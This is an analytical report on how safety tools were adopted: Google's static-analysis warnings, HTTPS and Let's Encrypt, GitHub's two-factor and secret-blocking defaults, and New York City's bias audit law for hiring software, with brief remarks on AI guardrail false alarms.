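Google had already learned that putting warnings into code review wasn't enough by itself. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three attempts to get engineers to use FindBugs, a free tool for the programming language Java:

1. In 2006 a small team began running FindBugs every night and putting the results on a dashboard. It found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard, which was outside their usual work and mixed old warnings with new ones.
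2. The team then sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16%. Many of the others were real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.
3. Finally, the team had FindBugs post comments during code review. Google abandoned this when it replaced its review tool in 2011. Engineers had lost confidence because so many warnings were unhelpful, and because each engineer could filter the comments, colleagues saw different warnings for the same code.

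*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) adds that the comments in code review were sometimes late or out of date. Only 35 developers at Google used the command-line version of FindBugs in 2014, and 20 of them used it once.

The third attempt had roughly the same timing as Infer's successful version, so Infer's success probably also depended on the quality of its warnings. Developers may ignore good warnings that arrive at the wrong time, and they stop reading even well-timed ones if too many are useless.

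### Why most warnings can be false

A tool that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, 10 of them faulty, and a checker flags 90% of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones. It flags 9 faulty changes and about 50 sound ones, so only about 15% of its warnings are real.

In general, if r is the share of changes that are faulty, c the share of faulty changes that the checker catches and f the share of sound changes that it flags, the share of warnings that are real is

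rc / [rc + f(1 − r)].

The table shows how this share depends on the checker and on the code.

| Faulty changes | Faults caught | Sound changes flagged | Real warnings per 1,000 changes | False warnings per 1,000 changes | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
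| 1% | 50% | 0.05% | 5 | 0.5 | 91% |

Catching every fault would barely raise the share of warnings that are real, because nearly all warnings come from sound changes. Checking only riskier code would raise it much more. If the checker covers all code, it can flag only about one sound change in 1,000 for 90% of its warnings to be real.

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is often to report only the clearest cases, as in the last row, but then half the faults are missed. This is why Facebook accepts more false alarms about security than about style. Many developers of AI products face a harder version of the problem. If one message in 10,000 to a shop's chatbot is dangerous, a guardrail that catches 90% of dangerous messages and blocks 1% of harmless ones will block about 100 harmless messages for each dangerous one it stops. A developer who looks through the blocked messages may reasonably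 conclude that the guardrail doesn't work.

### Tricorder and the "Not useful" button

Google's next system, Tricorder, runs many small checks on each change and shows the results in code review. A check may appear there only if developers feel that it points out a real issue at least 90% of the time. Tricorder's designers first chose this threshold somewhat arbitrarily, but developers seemed satisfied with it.

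Google judges warnings by what developers do about them, and calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. The term covers correct warnings that developers don't understand, but not mistaken ones that lead them to make the code clearer.

Each warning has a "Not useful" button, which sends a bug report to the people who wrote the check. Reviewers can also click "Please fix" to ask the code's author to address it. If "Not useful" clicks go above 10% relative to "Please fix" clicks, the Tricorder team turns the check off until its writers improve it.

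The bug reports often showed that a check was right but badly explained. One check warned developers who gave a text-formatting function more values than it could use. About once a week, someone who had used formatting codes the function didn't support reported that the check had miscounted. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to say that the function accepted only one code, "%s". Johnson and colleagues' interviewees had complained about messages in the same way, but they had no button for reporting the problem.

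Google also stopped letting individual engineers hide warnings. According to Google's book chapter on static analysis, complaints began immediately and revealed faults that had gone unnoticed while engineers could hide warnings. One C++ checker was also running on Objective-C files and producing nonsense, which nobody had fixed because Objective-C developers had hidden its results. A checker for web pages was so rarely helpful that Google turned it off.

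By January 2018 Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times. The clicks suggest that roughly 5% of warnings were unhelpful, close to Google's own estimate of just below 5%. If Google's estimate is based on clicks, it leaves out developers who ignored a warning without clicking, so the true share could be higher.

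Google's compilers, which turn code into programs a computer can run, reject code that contains the clearest bugs. Engineers had ignored compiler warnings, so the Java and C++ compilers now either stop with an error or show nothing. Before turning on a new error, the responsible team fixes every existing case in Google's code and sends the fixes to the code's owners for approval. Of the surveyed developers who received these fixes, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy.

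A compiler error forces developers to fix a bug even if they don't care about it. But Google uses compiler errors only for checks that never reject correct code, so it couldn't use one for a problem that requires judgement, such as whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous.

### Seeing colleagues use security tools

Code review also makes safety work visible. Reviewers can see a warning and whether the author ignored it, and Google says peer pressure from reviewers helps get warnings fixed. Neither company measured how much of the improvement came from this pressure and how much from better timing.

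Witschey and colleagues provide some evidence on social influence. They surveyed developers about security tools, including static analysis tools such as FindBugs. Respondents rated their agreement with various statements on a five-point scale, and the researchers tested which ratings predicted tool use. The table shows some of the results. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of using security tools double with each step up the scale, such as from "neutral" to "agree".

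| Statement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Has seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 |
| Superiors expect them to use security tools | 4.37 |
| Thinks the tools are cost-effective | 3.95 |
| Thinks the tools make their job easier | 3.62 |
| Employer often holds training on security tools | 2.65 |
| Is personally responsible for their software's security | 1.91 |
| Works on software for which security is very important | 1.49 |

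Suppose a developer who is neutral about a statement has a 25% chance of using security tools. An odds ratio of 4.46 would put the chance at about 60% for a developer who agrees with the statement, while a ratio of 1.49 would put it at only 33%. Telling developers that security matters may therefore increase tool use less than letting them watch a colleague use a tool. Members of the same research group had earlier interviewed 42 professional developers, and everyone whose employer required security tools used them.

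The survey shows correlations, and in some of them the causation could run the other way. People who use security tools probably talk to other users more, which gives them more chances to see what others do. Seeing a colleague use a tool is also different from seeing it prevent an attack, and the latter is closer to what Rogers meant by visible results.

The sample also makes the odds ratios less reliable. Of the first 194 respondents, who came from 14 companies, only 64 used security tools even occasionally. To find more users, the researchers recruited 61 people from mailing lists for these tools, 59 of whom were users. Nearly half the users in the combined sample came from the mailing lists, compared with 2 of the 132 non-users. Anything typical of people who join such lists, such as an interest in what other users are doing, would look like a cause of adoption. The researchers had already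 found that each of these statements correlated with tool use in the company sample, so the mailing lists can't have created the whole pattern, but they may have exaggerated it.

The survey also counted people as users if security tools automatically analysed their code. A developer could therefore count as a user because an employer had set up the tools, which may explain part of the link between tool use and superiors' expectations.

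Similar evidence comes from outside software development. For *The Effect of Social Influence on Security Sensitivity*, Das, Kim and colleagues (2014) interviewed members of the public and found that people often changed their security habits when they saw others using security features.

### What other companies can copy

Google keeps nearly all its code in one repository, and its engineers share one build system and one review tool. Because every change has to be reviewed, Tricorder's two or three maintainers could show warnings to almost every engineer without persuading each team to install anything. Facebook has a similar arrangement and specialists who improve the analysis. A company whose teams choose their own tools would have to set up the warnings separately for each team, and a start-up may not review its code at all. Amazon, Mozilla and Spotify also use Infer, which is free, but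 downloading it doesn't give a company Facebook's review process or specialists.

The accounts also come from the people who built the tools, and Google's team uses its figures to justify further investment. Both teams' openness about failures makes their accounts more credible, but neither company randomly assigned teams to get warnings in code review or in a list. Both companies had their own reasons to prevent crashes and security flaws, so better timing might do much less to get developers to act on warnings about harm to strangers.

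An AI team could try the same approach with evals. When a developer changes an agent's instructions, the review tool could run a set of test cases and post the failures as comments. But an agent's results vary from run to run, as Pan and colleagues' interviewees found. If an agent passes each of 50 independent tests 95% of the time, it will fail at least one of them in 92% of runs, even when the change did no harm. Developers would soon ignore those comments. The team could instead run every test many times and report only clear drops in the pass rate. That would produce fewer false alarms, but it would cost more and take longer. The Infer team found that results from a tool that takes an hour or more can come too late for the review.

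## HTTPS and two-factor login: what defaults and requirements did

Google and Facebook controlled when their engineers saw warnings because they owned the engineers' tools. Nobody has that control over the web, where millions of people and companies run their own sites. Yet most web traffic now uses HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol browsers use to fetch pages. HTTPS stops someone on the same network, such as a stranger on a café's wifi, from reading or altering a page on its way to the visitor. It also lets the browser check that it has reached the right site.

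HTTPS dates from about 1994, but twenty years later most web pages still loaded without encryption. Software developers could also use two-factor login for years before GitHub required many of them to.

### How the share of encrypted pages grew

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from about 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The share has barely grown since. Mozilla's figures for Firefox are lower. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues) reports a rise from under 30% in 2014 to over 80% at the end of 2024, using an old measure that undercounts HTTPS. A newer measure puts Firefox on Windows at 91% in early 2025.

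*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, examined adoption in detail in February 2017, midway through its rise. It shows how much the result depends on what one counts. Suppose two people search Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so only one in ten page loads is encrypted. The other returns to Google after each result, so about half of the page loads are encrypted.

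HTTPS adoption rates are very different when measured by websites instead of page loads. In the table, "by default" means a site sends visitors to the encrypted version even if they follow an unencrypted link.

| Sites | Early 2016 | February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 top non-Google sites: HTTPS available | 39% | 54% |
| 100 top non-Google sites: HTTPS by default | 24% | 44% |
| About a million sites: HTTPS available | 30% | 40% |
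| About a million sites: HTTPS by default | 5% | 10% |

In February 2017 most desktop browsing was already encrypted, but only a tenth of the million sites used HTTPS by default. The share of browsing that is encrypted depends mostly on the decisions of a few very large companies, while the number of sites using HTTPS depends on those of many small ones.

### Free certificates and automatic installation

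To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a file in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms the site's identity. Aas, Barnes and colleagues found in *Let's Encrypt* that the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate in 2015. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and they had to repeat the work every year or so. About 20% of certificates expired before anyone renewed them. Price wasn't the only obstacle, since one seller had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011.

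Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated most of the work of getting one. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt responds with a test that only someone in control of the site could pass, such as putting a particular file at a particular address. If the site passes, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, and the program installs it and later renews it. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage site owners to automate renewal.

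By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates and covered 155 million domain names. It spent about $3 million in 2018, not counting donated services, or roughly two cents per domain name.

Many site owners never decided whether to use HTTPS. Small sites often use a hosting company that controls the server, and before Let's Encrypt many hosts either didn't offer HTTPS or told customers to upload their own certificate. About 200 hosts then built Let's Encrypt into their services. Wix and Squarespace did so for all their customers. Unified Layer, the company behind Bluehost and HostGator, hosted 27% of all publicly reachable names with a Let's Encrypt certificate. Aas and colleagues point out that few hosts could have done this if they'd had to pay for every certificate.

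### Search ranking and browser warnings

In 2014, Google began to rank HTTPS sites slightly higher, which it described as "a very lightweight signal". Felt and colleagues say that this encourages adoption in theory, and Kerschbaumer and colleagues presume that it helped, but neither paper measures the effect.

Browser makers pressured site owners more visibly. From early 2017 Chrome and Firefox warned people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. Chrome later labelled all unencrypted pages "Not Secure". Browsers also stopped giving unencrypted sites some features, such as access to a visitor's location.

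In October 2026 Chrome went further and began asking users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people often overlook the label, which appears only after the connection has exposed their data.

Chrome could hardly have introduced its strictest warning in 2015. If 40% of pages used HTTPS, someone who opened 500 pages a week would have met about 300 unencrypted ones, and people who see that many warnings learn to click through them. At 98%, the same person would meet about ten, and Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for sites that the person visits regularly. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week. The strictest warning became practical only because cheaper certificates, hosts' defaults and milder warnings had already moved most pages to HTTPS.

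Leaving the choice to users achieved little. Firefox has a strict mode that asks before opening any unencrypted page. Only about two million people have turned it on, and a third of them turned it off again. A gentler mode tries HTTPS first and, if that fails, loads the unencrypted page without a warning. Firefox made this mode the default in private windows and for typed addresses. In early 2025 it accounted for 13 times as many upgraded page loads as the strict mode.

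### Why the effects are hard to separate

All these changes overlapped and applied to nearly everybody, so there is no group of similar sites that got free certificates but no warnings. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list the likely causes without choosing between them. Felt and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt and hosting platforms for the growth among small sites, and public demand and HTTPS-only features for the growth among large ones. Aas and colleagues say Let's Encrypt caused significant growth, but they include the people who built it. One of them, Richard Barnes, also worked on the paper by Felt and colleagues.

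Free certificates can't directly explain much of the growth in encrypted page loads. None of the 100 most popular sites used Let's Encrypt until mid-2019, and companies such as Facebook could easily afford a $178 certificate. Let's Encrypt certificates protected only 3.6% of the new encrypted connections that users of Firefox's test version made.

Aas and colleagues provide better evidence in a chart tracking 141,000 sites that stayed among the top million from 2015 to 2019. The table shows the changes between their snapshots.

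| Period | Fall in unencrypted sites | As a share of those left | Rise in sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 to January 2016 | 5,862 | 9% | 330 |
| January 2016 to February 2017 | 7,769 | 14% | 7,869 |
| February 2017 to January 2018 | 18,396 | 38% | 10,127 |
| January 2018 to January 2019 | 9,753 | 32% | 11,903 |

Other certificate providers would account for more than a quarter of the growth over the whole period even if every site that used Let's Encrypt was new to encryption. Their true share must be larger, because many of those sites had switched from another provider.

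In the third row, the fall in unencrypted sites more than doubled in the year after the first browser warnings, while Let's Encrypt grew only slightly faster than before. This suggests that the warnings influenced fairly popular sites. It is far from proof, because the Bass model also predicts a burst of imitation in the middle of the adoption curve, and some hosts were adding encryption at the same time.

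Free certificates and browser warnings were available in Japan, the United States and Sudan, but HTTPS spread at different speeds in the three countries. In February 2017, only 36% of page loads in Chrome on Windows were encrypted in Japan, compared with 63% in the United States. By early 2025, 94% of page loads in Firefox were encrypted in Japan, compared with 51% in Sudan.

### GitHub's two-factor requirement

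Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It protects the account's owner, but when software developers use it, much of the benefit goes to others. An attacker who takes over the account of a popular library's maintainer can send malicious code to everyone who installs the library.

GitHub had long offered two-factor login as an option. In May 2022, it announced in *Software security starts with the developer* that everyone who contributes code on the site would have to use two-factor login by the end of 2023. *GitHub rolling out two-factor authentication to millions of users* (Greenberg, 2023) describes a nine-month rollout starting on 13 March 2023.

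GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who were required to turn on two-factor login in 2023 did so. Among all active contributors, including people who only comment on other people's code, use rose by 54%. The overall increase was much smaller than the 95% suggests because GitHub started with the accounts that could do the most damage, and many active users were never required to turn it on.

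GitHub's results don't include the share of contributors who used two-factor login voluntarily. If the number of active contributors stayed about the same, a 54% rise means that at most 65% used it before, and the share may have been far lower. If it was 20%, for example, it rose to about 31%.

GitHub doesn't explain what happened to the remaining 5% of those who received the requirement. Some may have had abandoned accounts, and others may have stopped contributing.

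Support requests about two-factor login fell by a third, which GitHub credits to its earlier work on the sign-up process. Account recovery requests that needed a lot of staff time fell by 54%, mainly because software took over much of the checking. GitHub also asked people to test their second factor 28 days after setting it up. GitHub says this helped 25% of users fix a mistake or replace a lost factor, though it's unclear whether that means 25% of all users or only of those with a problem. GitHub doesn't say how many people permanently lost access.

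Requiring two-factor login probably gave GitHub a stronger reason to improve the sign-up process. Developers who found it confusing could no longer just give up, so they would write to GitHub's support staff instead.

### Blocking leaked passwords and keys

Developers sometimes accidentally leave passwords or access keys in code they publish. GitHub's push protection scans code as it arrives and stops the upload if it finds one. The developer can then remove the password or key, or override the block.

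At first, only paying customers could use GitHub's push protection, which blocks code uploads that contain secrets such as access keys, and they had to turn it on. *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) reports that it prevented 17,000 potential leaks in about 13 months. In February 2024, GitHub began turning it on for everyone who uploads code to a public repository, according to *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). About a year later, GitHub reported that the default had blocked millions of secrets. Much of the increase came from covering far more people, but push protection had already been free for public repositories for months before it became the default.

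It isn't clear how often people override the block. GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* explains that each organisation can see its own overrides and the reasons people gave, but there doesn't seem to be a published rate for the whole site.

*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search of 224 million public repositories by Truffle Security, which makes a secret scanner. The company tested which of the credentials it found still worked, and it estimates that the default block roughly halved the rate at which credentials that GitHub recognises reach public code. If developers overrode the block in every remaining case, the override rate for working credentials would be about 50%. The true rate could well be lower, because a secret can also be exposed when someone makes a private repository public. It could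 also be higher, because the scan missed credentials that developers published and then cancelled.

Even the halving shows that a default people can override works only partly. The default prevented many leaks without anyone having to be persuaded to install a scanner, but just under 200,000 of the working credentials reached GitHub after it began.

### Four levers and who could use them

These cases involve four ways to increase adoption, and each was available to different organisations.

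| Lever | Example | Who used it | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Free automatic certificates | Let's Encrypt, with donated money | Progress on its charitable mission |
| A default people can change | Encryption by hosts, blocking of secrets | Hosting companies, GitHub | Safer service and probably fewer complaints |
| A visible penalty | Browser warnings, lower search ranking | Google, Mozilla | Safer browsing for their own users |
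| A requirement | Two-factor login | GitHub | Fewer hijacked accounts and more trust in the code it hosts |

Mozilla had a reason to help with two of these. Its staff helped start Let's Encrypt, and its browser then warned about sites that still had no certificate. A browser maker loses little by showing a warning as long as users don't switch to a rival browser, while the site's owner has to do the work. Google and Mozilla began warning at about the same time, which made users less likely to switch to avoid the warnings.

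An organization needs more power to impose a requirement than to issue a warning. GitHub could require two-factor login because developers would find it hard to leave a site where their colleagues and projects are. A small competitor that did the same might have lost its users. Governments also have this power, and the White House used it to require HTTPS on American federal websites.

A flower shop gains little from hiding its opening hours from eavesdroppers, so its owner might never pay for an HTTPS certificate. But once the web host has installed one by default, the owner has no reason to remove it, because encryption barely slows a modern site down. A default can therefore overcome an externality if keeping the tool causes almost no trouble. Many AI guardrails don't meet this condition, because their delays and false alarms give developers a reason to turn them off.

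Some of the remaining gap is due to neglect. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads in Chrome. Thompson and colleagues say that switching to HTTPS wasn't especially hard for many of these companies, but they had never given it attention. Chrome's upcoming warning gave them a reason to do so.

### When a default needs local choices

A flower shop and a bank can use the same kind of HTTPS certificate, and software can check whether it works. Two-factor login is also nearly the same for everyone, and neither needs much judgement once it is set up.

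Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls a web address, which requires no judgement. Some other providers also have a person read documents to check that a real company is behind the site. Let's Encrypt doesn't offer this, so a fraudster's site can have a valid certificate.

HTTPS spread much less on private networks, where the same address can belong to different devices. Many home routers use the address 192.168.0.1, for example, so no certificate provider can verify who owns it. Private addresses like this account for most of the remaining unencrypted page loads in Chrome. Excluding them raises the HTTPS share on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%. Chrome's new default doesn't warn users about unencrypted connections to these addresses.

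GitHub's block has a similar limit. An access key from a large cloud company has a recognisable format, but a database password can look like any other word. The block doesn't recognise the form of 51.8% of the working credentials in Truffle Security's scan. GitHub now also has an AI model that reads the surrounding code. Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub’s model for secret detection*, report that it raised by 11.5% a weighted measure of how often developers accept the alerts. But GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) comes with a billing notice, so the checks that need more judgement don't seem to be a free default for everyone.

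Repository owners can also block a change from being merged into the main code until someone has dealt with every secret in it. By default, the rule covers only recognisable formats, according to GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026), so an owner whose company uses its own style of key has to describe that style to GitHub.

AI developers face this problem with most safety tools. A platform can turn on tracing or a content filter for every customer, but each company still has to write tests for its own rules.

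A requirement alone wouldn't solve this. GitHub's software can check whether an account has a second factor, but it would be much harder to distinguish a careful set of tests from three easy questions somebody wrote to satisfy the rule.

A strict default could at least force someone to make the local choice. For example, an agent platform might require a person to approve every refund until the shop sets a limit. The delays would annoy the staff, so somebody would soon set one. They might choose $50 after looking at past orders, or $10,000 just to stop the approval requests.

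## New York City's bias audit law and the new frontier AI laws

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of certain software that screens job applicants, and to publish a summary of the results. No government had previously required such audits of commercial AI products. The audits use the same kind of metrics as fairness toolkits, so the law is a fairly direct test of what happens when measuring bias becomes mandatory. California, New York State, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that cover developers of the most powerful AI models.

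### What employers must measure and publish

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. The auditor can't have helped build the tool, and can't work for or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The main thing the auditor measures is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

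If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get an interview, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The auditor calculates the ratio for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two, which makes 23 ratios in all. The table shows four of the 14 combinations in an example from the city's rules.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
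| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law. A rejected applicant might still use the figure in a lawsuit under a different law.

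The ratios are unreliable for small groups. If one more Native American woman had been selected, the ratio for that group would have been 0.90 instead of 0.79. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 Native American women in the example are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio, which is the only one below 0.8. The summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate.

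For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

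The employer must post the summary in the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a new violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000.

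### 18 audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for these documents in October and November 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

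The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, but Wright and colleagues added employers whose audits they had found in an earlier search, so the 5% probably overstates how common audits were among the other employers. On the other hand, the students missed some audits, and emails to the employers turned up two more.

Some of the other 95% may not have used automated hiring tools. Others may have used one but decided that the law didn't cover it, or posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. Some employers probably broke the law, because they had never heard of it or because they paid for an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

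The main difficulty is the city's definition of a covered tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law covers résumé-scoring software if an employer bases 40% of its decision on the software's score, 30% on a recruiter's rating and 30% on a test. If the employer raises the rating's weight to 40% and lowers the test's to 20%, the law no longer covers the software, even though the software and its score's weight are the same.

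Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, because of the law. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, says employers are exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role.

Later counts were also low. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that a public tracker listed 25 companies with audits in September 2024, two of which had since taken them down. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applications, but that figure is a poor estimate of how many the law covers, because some of the software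 may only store résumés or may not influence decisions enough to count.

### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, for a total of 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

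More than half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios out of 386. These results may be compatible, because the samples differ and the 53% is a share of audits rather than of ratios. An audit can contain 23 ratios, and if each had an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such audits would contain at least one.

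Published audits may also be more favourable than unpublished ones. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed people who do these audits. According to Wright and colleagues, the auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit but declined to publish it. A company's lawyers might well prefer a small fine from the city to publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit. The law has therefore caused more testing than the public reports show, and they are a poor guide to how biased hiring tools are.

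Missing data makes even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x).

In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 66%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, but under it, 70% of the published ratios could have true values below 0.8. If the people with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants,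 the figure would be 28%.

Some audits contain very little information about the employer that posted them. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses of hiring tools sold by HireVue. One employer might interview the top half of candidates and another the top tenth, so a pooled result could be wrong for both.

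About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants, which the rules allow when there isn't enough real data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to look fair to every group, even if the real tool is biased.

Some omissions did break the rules. Employers must publish the date they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find it for 86% of the audits. They found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, in which case they didn't need a new audit.

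### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the bias audit law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for its lack of expertise. The department took an "education-first approach" and mostly waited for complaints.

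The department received only two complaints about hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Candidates often don't know that software rejected them, and those who do would have had trouble reporting it. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's work over the same period and published the results in December 2025. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to test it, 75% of the calls never reached the department and one caller was told to complain to the employer, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

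The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. Researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published an audit, so both reviews left out employers that had published nothing, where the most serious violations would be.

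Timko and Schmidt describe the department's response in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced the HireVue reports with matching results. The department agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this isn't very reassuring because the department wasn't looking for any.

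Employers had little financial reason to comply. Suppose an audit costs $10,000 and an employer expects a $44,000 fine if the city catches it without one. On these figures alone, the audit saves money only if the chance of getting caught is above about 23%. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions when they published in 2025, so most employers could reasonably have thought the chance was far lower.

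### What changed in 2026

Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money, more staff, and a new research and analytics division. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Law firms gain business from such warnings, but the larger budget is a real change from the situation Mayuga described.

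More inspectors won't solve the separate problem of how the law defines a covered tool. Fisher Phillips describes proposed state laws that would close the exemption and let applicants sue both employers and the companies that develop and sell the tools. In City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city council ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the different approaches of two other states, Illinois and Connecticut. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they have tested it. Employers must also tell employees about the AI, although the state has postponed the detailed rules. Starting in October 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not bias audits. Its courts may still consider an employer's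 anti-bias testing when deciding a discrimination claim.

Connecticut's law could give employers a better reason to test than New York City's, because an employer that tests carefully and fixes what it finds may have a stronger defence if it is sued. An employer that publishes a bad result in New York City gives evidence to people who might sue it. Connecticut's law hasn't taken effect, so nobody knows whether it will lead employers to test carefully and fix problems, and some may do just enough testing to have something to show a judge.

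### Whether the mandate led to use or paperwork

Local Law 144 has led to some testing. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing firms, and some employers paid for audits they never published. One employer avoided using its tools in the city. Others may have relied more on human judgement to avoid the law, which could help or hurt applicants, since recruiters can be biased too.

There is much less evidence that anyone used the results to improve a tool. The law doesn't require an employer to fix or explain a low ratio. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

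The law also encouraged companies to make the required tests cheaper. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company, Eticas, built by tailoring its broader method for auditing bias to the law's requirements. Such software lowers the cost of complying, but an employer that only wants to comply has no reason to buy the broader audit.

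In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur point out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can use this freedom to investigate properly or can just fill in the 23 ratios.

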